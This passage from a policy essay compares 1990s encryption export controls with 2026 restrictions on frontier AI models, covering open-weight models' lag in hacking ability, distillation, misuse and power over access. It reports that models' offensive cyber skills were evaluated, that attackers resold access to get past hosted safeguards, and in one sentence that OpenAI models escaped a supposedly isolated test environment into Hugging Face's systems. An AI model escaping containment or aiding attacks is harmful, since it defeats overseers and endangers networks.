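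But at the size worked out above, 760 H100s could hold about twenty running copies of Kimi K3, enough for a good deal of hacking. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, so a Chinese customer that hides its identity by buying through a foreign company may escape it.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Computing power is the obvious chokepoint. Restricting it can limit who trains the next model and how many copies of the current one a group can run at once, but it cannot stop a small group from running a few copies. Toner likewise thinks chip controls are useless for keeping eight chips out of someone's basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest clusters.

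### How far behind open-weight models are

Opponents of the encryption controls could point to strong foreign products. For AI, foreign availability depends largely on open-weight models, because the leading ones come from Chinese companies and the US government cannot recall them by order. Researchers measure how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding when the best closed models first reached the same scores. AISI has published estimates of this lag, as has the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight models*.

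| Source and date of estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these gaps are only months long. It is unclear whether the gap in hacking is closing, because the two organisations used different tests and closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026. A gap of a few months does not always mean a small difference in ability. Epoch AI likens the average gap in general ability in early 2026 to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

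Kimi K3 is a practical example of such a gap. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A week after the release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which describes how well the model could hack.

In one test, Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It scored 32 percent for its progress toward working exploits, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. But it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

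The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did so only about three months later, though much less reliably.

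Foreign availability therefore depends on the target. By July 2026, restricting American models could no longer stop attackers who were already inside a small, badly defended network from automating the rest of the attack. Restrictions could still deny them the most reliable tools for breaking into a modern browser. The evaluators called their results preliminary and noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and had been built with a route for the attack.

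The evaluators also turned off the American models' safeguards, which the public cannot do as easily. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that another group set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An attacker may find a weaker model that complies more useful than a stronger one that refuses, so the gap in practice may be smaller than the measured one.

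### The dispute over distillation

Chinese companies may be keeping up partly by distillation, training their models on the answers of American ones, as Anthropic has alleged. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so weak at writing exploits. That is plausible, because a model cannot learn to write exploits from the answers of a hosted model that refuses to write them. But Moonshot may have put less effort into the model's hacking ability, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

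What limiting access to hosted models can achieve depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models' answers. If they rely on them heavily, the limits would lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. If they rely mostly on their own research, the limits would deprive legitimate users of a model without giving defenders any more time. American companies have a commercial reason to blame copying, and Chinese companies have one to deny it.

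Using a strong cipher, by contrast, did not help anyone design one, so the US government never had to worry that foreign customers could become manufacturers by using the ciphers they bought.

### Evidence of misuse

The evidence that people misuse AI is much broader than the evidence Louis Freeh gave Congress about encryption in 1997, though it seldom shows how much difference the AI made. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary of Anthropic's data by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 misused accounts. About two-thirds were used to write malicious software, and 6.5 percent were used for help moving around inside a network the attacker had already entered. These figures leave out anyone who used another company's models, and skilled attackers may prefer open-weight models to avoid being watched.

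On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using software built for testing defences, which lets a model carry out a break-in largely by itself. They ran it with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to attack the European Commission in October.

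The centre thought AI was helping attackers exploit familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly, but had not given them any new techniques. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the centre had seen. The programs were also easy to detect, although future versions might be stealthier.

Martin's account gives no number of attacks, so the size of the rise is hard to tell. Three weeks earlier, British officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws but said experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

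The attackers' choice of tools is more useful for judging export controls than the number of attacks would be. A restriction on the newest closed models would not have affected someone using an open one, and the trade in resold access shows that people also get past the checks on hosted models. By autumn 2026, governments could no longer prevent this kind of attack by restricting models. They could at most have delayed it by restricting models of that ability when they were new.

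### What a delay is worth

Toner expects dangerous capabilities to spread and focuses on what people should do before that happens. She calls the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software and planning for recovery. For biological weapons, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

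Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, so societies should also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. Toner supports short delays that lengthen the buffer and better forecasts that let defenders start sooner. She opposes trying to block a capability's spread indefinitely, which she thinks would be ineffective and damaging to freedom.

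As with AI restrictions, the best argument for the encryption controls was that they gave time to adapt. But only a few agencies had to adapt then, and they had years, whereas every hospital, bank and power company may have to adapt to AI within months.

#### A gate that holds for six and a half months

Suppose a new closed model can find and exploit serious flaws that earlier models missed, and its developer offers it only to trusted organisations. If Epoch AI's October estimate applies, an open-weight model will match it in about six and a half months.

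The trusted organisations would probably find flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, has reportedly uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. For comparison, the Linux project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, repaired just over a thousand flaws of all kinds in October 2026.

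In a hypothetical case, the trusted organisations find 10,000 flaws at the start, software makers repair 1,000 a month, and customers take three months to install each repair. When the open-weight model arrives, the makers have repaired 6,500 flaws, but customers are protected only against the 3,500 repaired in the first three and a half months. If customers installed repairs within two weeks, they would be protected against 6,000. Faster installation would help them as much as restricting access to the model for another two and a half months.

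Slow installation is also dangerous because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent repairs to the Firefox browser, and it produced 8 working exploits. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 repairs to Windows, without seeing the source code. Open-weight models can now do some of this. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. Once a maker repairs a flaw, customers may have only days to act, no matter how long access to the most capable models stays restricted.

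#### Defenders outside the gate

A defender may also lack access to the restricted model, as most organisations did in late June 2026. It still benefits when trusted organisations repair widely used software such as Windows, but it cannot use the model to check its own programs or look for mistakes in its own network. For that, it has to wait for an open-weight equivalent, which attackers can download on the same day. It therefore gets no head start in securing these systems, and if attackers have already bought access from a reseller, they are ahead of it.

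Weaker models can make up some of the difference. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much defensive work, such as reviewing code and prioritizing repairs, does not need a frontier model. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that the company had believed was isolated and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, The Decoder reported.

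Access to the best model does not guarantee a good defence either. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to run by themselves. A tool that fails nine times in ten can still be useful to an attacker, but it is too unreliable to reconfigure a hospital's network.

Toner accepts that adaptation might not be enough. The buffer could be too short, several threats could arrive together, or infrastructure operators could be too hard to reform. The example gives some support to this worry, because even if customers installed every repair within two weeks, they would still be exposed to 4,000 of the 10,000 flaws on the day the open-weight model appeared.

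## Who gains power when access to frontier AI is restricted?

Whoever decides who may use a restricted model gains power. Governments can gain it over companies and citizens, a few AI companies over their customers and rivals, and the countries where those companies are based over everyone else. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic raised all three concerns. They need different remedies, because moving a decision from a company to its government weakens the company but strengthens the government.

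### Governments over companies and citizens

A government that can refuse a licence can ask for something in return for granting one. The Clinton administration did this in 1996, when it let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop key recovery. It published those terms and offered them to every company, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to one company and set no public standard.

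In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, as Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. He cited past limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. Michael also manages the government's relationship with AI companies as a vice chair of the White House's AI task force. His remarks are the clearest evidence that some officials see export controls as a way to discipline American companies, as well as to keep technology from foreigners.

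Michael also said that the June controls came within two hours of Anthropic's refusal to withdraw a model. A government may need to act that fast in an emergency, but two hours is very little time to test a disputed technical claim. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings to the Treasury Secretary, setting off a 24-hour scramble. Rasser argues that, without a trusted way to evaluate such findings, the government was left taking one company's word over another's.

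The officials involved were also hostile to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Trump had called it an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Michael had called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" on social media. Other companies have now seen a developer refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and then lose its best products to an export order. Even if the two events were unrelated, the next company may find it harder to refuse, so the government's power over AI companies can also give it more power over citizens.

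The government also put its own agencies among the first to get Mythos 5 back, while the public waited. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, explains why exclusive access could eventually become dangerous. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader with sole control of AI that surpassed human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking would depend on far fewer people. The paper also treats company executives as a threat, since they could demand exclusive access to their own companies' models.

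The events of June 2026 showed that officials could quickly decide who had one of the best hacking tools in the world, without asking Congress or a court. They were not directly a step towards a coup, because the paper concerns AI much more capable than anything that existed when it appeared in April 2025, and access shared by more than 100 organisations is hardly exclusive. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent organisations and avoiding a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They also want developers to guard their models closely against theft, so they are not arguing for publishing all model weights.

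### AI companies over customers and rivals

Companies were restricting access before the government did. Anthropic had chosen who could use Mythos Preview, and Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had access. Anthropic had a good reason to be selective, because it could not sell the model to everyone without also selling it to criminals. But the organisations it chose could check their software with a tool that their competitors could not buy.

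The approved list for Mythos 5 remained in place after the legal controls ended on 30 June. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that Anthropic was working with the government to extend access beyond the organisations already approved. A company turned away under such an arrangement may not know whether Anthropic or the government made the decision, and it has no government order to challenge in court.

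Hosted access also gives a developer power over the customers it accepts. When Fable 5's filters detected a risky request, an older and weaker model answered instead. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first told users about this switch except when the filters flagged possible distillation. AI researchers objected that Anthropic was misleading users and holding back open research. Anthropic apologised and made the hidden switches visible two days after the model's release. A company could use the same method to give its competitors worse answers without their knowing.

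Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. This gave the company a temporary record of what its customers were working on. Sellers of encryption software in the 1990s had no such record, because the programs ran on customers' own computers.

#### Compliance costs

Restrictions can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. There are no good public figures for what such checks cost. If they cost $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on them, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20 percent.

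Critics suspect this is partly why some AI companies ask for regulation. Two days before the order, Amodei called for binding safety rules, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Michael made a similar point about companies that ask the government to stop them before their rivals can get ahead. Amodei's proposal would cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That would spare most start-ups the cost of testing, though not necessarily of checking their users' identities.

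The June order fits this suspicion poorly because it hurt Anthropic and helped its main competitor. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though it had completed the same 32-step simulated attack as Mythos Preview, if less often. OpenAI's advantage was brief, because two weeks later the government asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. A company that asks for restrictions cannot be sure that officials will apply them in its favour.

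A dispute in July is better evidence that companies' positions follow their interests. After reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights. They argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the leading closed-model developers did not sign, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Those two companies compete with free Chinese models, while Nvidia sells chips that run them. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong, but officials should not rely on either side for a neutral assessment of the danger.

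### Producing countries over everyone else

The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI and produce the fifty top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with other networks that a few countries dominate, such as the system banks use to send payment messages. They draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a country at the centre of a network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). The June order was an example of the chokepoint effect. Surveillance is at least possible too, because foreigners who use American models send their questions to American companies.

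Allied politicians reacted with alarm. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that politicians across the political spectrum called for Europe to have its own AI, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands.

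President Macron took a more immediate approach at that month's G7 summit, where he discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He was asking for Europeans to be on the approved list, which would have helped them but left Washington in control of the list.

The privacy association IAPP published an analysis arguing that the order was probably not aimed at Europe, and that officials used export law to deal with a safety problem because it was the only tool available. This fits the first two weeks, when the models were also unavailable to Americans. But the approved list of 26 June left out organisations abroad, which made it more nationalistic than Anthropic's own list for Mythos Preview, which had covered 15 countries.

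Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to use such selective access as a bargaining tool. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, in return for support for a very large AI data centre. Smaller countries with less money to invest would have less to bargain with.

#### Can other countries become independent?

Allies have responded to this kind of dependence before. Until 2000 the United States made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

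Frontier AI is harder to duplicate because the cost of keeping up rises every year. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts of power, while a single cluster for training frontier models uses 25 to 35 times as much. In one index of national AI programmes, about 70 percent of projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. The European Commission plans to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but it announced this before the June order and has not settled how to pay for the expansion. Most countries can probably reduce their dependence but not end it.

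A country could insure itself more cheaply by downloading open-weight models and keeping enough computers to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a foreign hosting service can close. A stored model would keep working whatever the US or Chinese government did. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that relied on them would depend on China to allow the release of newer ones.

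Using this power may also weaken it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the June order led foreign customers to look elsewhere. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. But Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, and an order issued in mid-June can explain little of a rise that took more than a year. This evidence shows that customers had alternatives, but not that the order caused many of them to switch.

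### Three positions on restricting access

People who acknowledge these risks disagree about whether restrictions are worth them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation. They want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips and protecting model weights from theft, much as governments guard nuclear materials. If one successful attack could kill millions of people, some concentration of power may be acceptable to prevent it.

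In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If he is right, publishing the best models would give away an enormous military advantage. But an advantage that large also makes it more worrying for any government, including a democratic one, to hold such models without effective oversight.

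Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), prefer resilience, or making society better able to withstand misuse, to nonproliferation. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. Jeremy Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), warned that licensing powerful models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to have them. The Stimson Center applies this argument to Mythos, contending that restrictions divert money and attention from better defences. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. That was a poor decision for a government worried about AI-assisted hacking, but a government can restrict a model and still fund its defences. The Stimson Center also accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right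 for the first model of its kind.

Supporters of openness also have to account for the power that open release creates. It gives attackers a tool that nobody can take back, and it gives influence to the countries whose companies publish the best models. An authoritarian government could use an open-weight model to monitor its citizens, and the developer could not stop it. Open release also doesn't give everyone equal power, since the largest models still need expensive chips.

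The third position is to restrict access under rules set by Congress. Amodei proposes that independent testers assess powerful models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, but the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Anthropic has endorsed this approach. Rasser and Rozenshtein also want Congress to create a proper framework.

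Amodei doubts that governments or companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI. He therefore suggests that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. A rule that reserved the best models for federal agencies and approved companies would deny most people that access.

Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly defenders can adapt. Software makers can repair a flaw within days once they know about it, so the case for openness is stronger for hacking. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage. There is no equivalent of a software update to protect the public from a new disease. A restriction that would be excessive for a model that finds software flaws could therefore be reasonable for one that helps design a pathogen.

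### Five gates compared

Governments have restricted access to encryption and AI in several ways, and these distribute power differently. The table uses the main example of each.

| Gate | Who is kept out | Who keeps access | Who can revoke it | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication limits (NSA review of papers, 1980s) | Readers of any withheld work | The authors and the NSA | Nobody, once a paper is out | A committee of five, whose advice authors could ignore |
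| Capped strength (40-bit exports, 1990s) | Most foreign customers | Americans, and foreign buyers with a licence for stronger products | Nobody, for copies already sold | Officials; no court reviewed State Department licensing |
| Escrow (Clipper, 1993) | Eavesdroppers without the keys | Users, and investigators who obtain both key components | The government, by using the keys to remove a user's privacy | A judge for ordinary criminal wiretaps, but not for releasing the keys |
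| Approved-user access (Mythos 5, 2026) | Organisations not on the list | Listed companies and federal agencies | Anthropic or the Commerce Department, at any time | No outside body; courts on narrow grounds |
| Hardware control (advanced chips, since 2022) | Chinese companies and suspected intermediaries | Most other buyers, some with a licence | The Commerce Department for future sales, but not for chips already delivered | Officials; courts on narrow grounds |

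Approved-user access gives the people who control it the most continuing power, because they can take away something a customer already uses. This also makes it the most precise gate, since a company can cut off one attacker without affecting anyone else. It has some of the weakest outside review of the five.

Controlling hardware is less intrusive than monitoring what people ask a model, and it leaves existing chips in their owners' hands. But it gives the producing country great power over others, which officials can trade for something unrelated to AI safety. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes US policy in December 2026 as a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement. If Washington relaxed chip controls as part of a wider deal, customers elsewhere could reasonably doubt that the controls had been essential to security.

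### What would limit the power of the gatekeeper?

Published criteria would make it harder to single out one company. If the standard in June had been the ability to find certain kinds of software flaw, officials would have had to explain why it applied to Fable 5 and not to GPT-5.5. Officials would still have discretion, because they would choose the tests and interpret the results. Criteria can also be unpredictable, as with China's proposed rule for the world's ten most capable models. Amodei's limit of four named risks is useful mainly because it would prevent officials from blocking a model for its politics.

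An expiry date would force officials to justify keeping a restriction. It would not have helped in June, when the controls lasted only eighteen days, unless the limit had been very short. The encryption record suggests two other ways it can fail. The Export Administration Act lapsed in 1994, but the President kept its controls in force by executive order. The 1996 key-recovery bargain required companies to renew their permission every six months, which gave officials regular opportunities to pressure them. A restriction should therefore end unless officials produce new evidence, and someone other than the official who imposed it should decide on renewal. For hacking, six months would be a sensible starting point, since open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to catch up.

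Officials can use a foreign-availability test to check whether a restriction would keep a capability from anyone who couldn't get it elsewhere. For AI, they have to apply the test to a particular ability, because Kimi K3 could partly replace the best American models for some attacks but not for others. They should also count models sold in the United States, or they could restrict one American company while its competitor sold the same capability.

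Any developer facing a restriction could point to another developer's equally dangerous model. Officials serious about the danger would then have to restrict all such American models together, which would be fairer but far more disruptive. If a foreign company had already published the weights of such a model, officials could do nothing about them. A restriction would then mostly burden law-abiding users, and the money for enforcing it would be better spent on defence.

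Independent review matters more than the other safeguards because someone has to judge whether a model meets the criteria, whether the evidence justifies renewal and whether a foreign model is comparable. The center that tested Anthropic's new safeguards in June belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so its conclusion was not independent, though it may well have been right. Clipper had a similar weakness because both agencies holding the keys answered to the President.

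Rasser proposes that Congress create a new agency with its own funding, protection from industry influence and arrangements for allies to recognise one another's reviews. Critics fear that AI companies or politicians would capture it. He replies that the June process was already open to capture, because an unverified claim by one company led the government to shut down another's product. That is a good argument for a formal process, but it doesn't prove that a new agency would resist pressure. China has reviewed more than 700 generative AI models before release, which shows that regular review is feasible. But it also uses that system to control political content, so the agency's legal limits matter as much as its technical skill.

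A review also has to be quick. One solution is to let officials impose an emergency restriction immediately, then require independent experts to examine the evidence within a few days and a court to hear any appeal. The experts could see classified information without publishing it. Fable 5 would still have been offline for a short time, even if the government was wrong, but someone outside the dispute could have checked whether the bypass was as dangerous as officials believed.

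Giving defenders access would reduce the harm a restriction does while it lasts. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping models available to cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams, including those in allied countries. But this requires another approved-user list, which gives more power to whoever draws it up. The 1990s rules for bank-only encryption had the same drawback.

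A better rule would define who qualifies, for example any hospital or water company that meets a published security standard, and let rejected applicants appeal. A small hospital could then get access without knowing anyone at Anthropic or in the government. Approving more organisations would give attackers more places to steal a login, though the developer can monitor each account and close it if someone misuses it.

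These safeguards would be much stronger in a law than in a policy the administration can change. But Congress would also need to limit the President's power to waive them, since President Clinton used an executive order to set aside the foreign-availability requirement for encryption.
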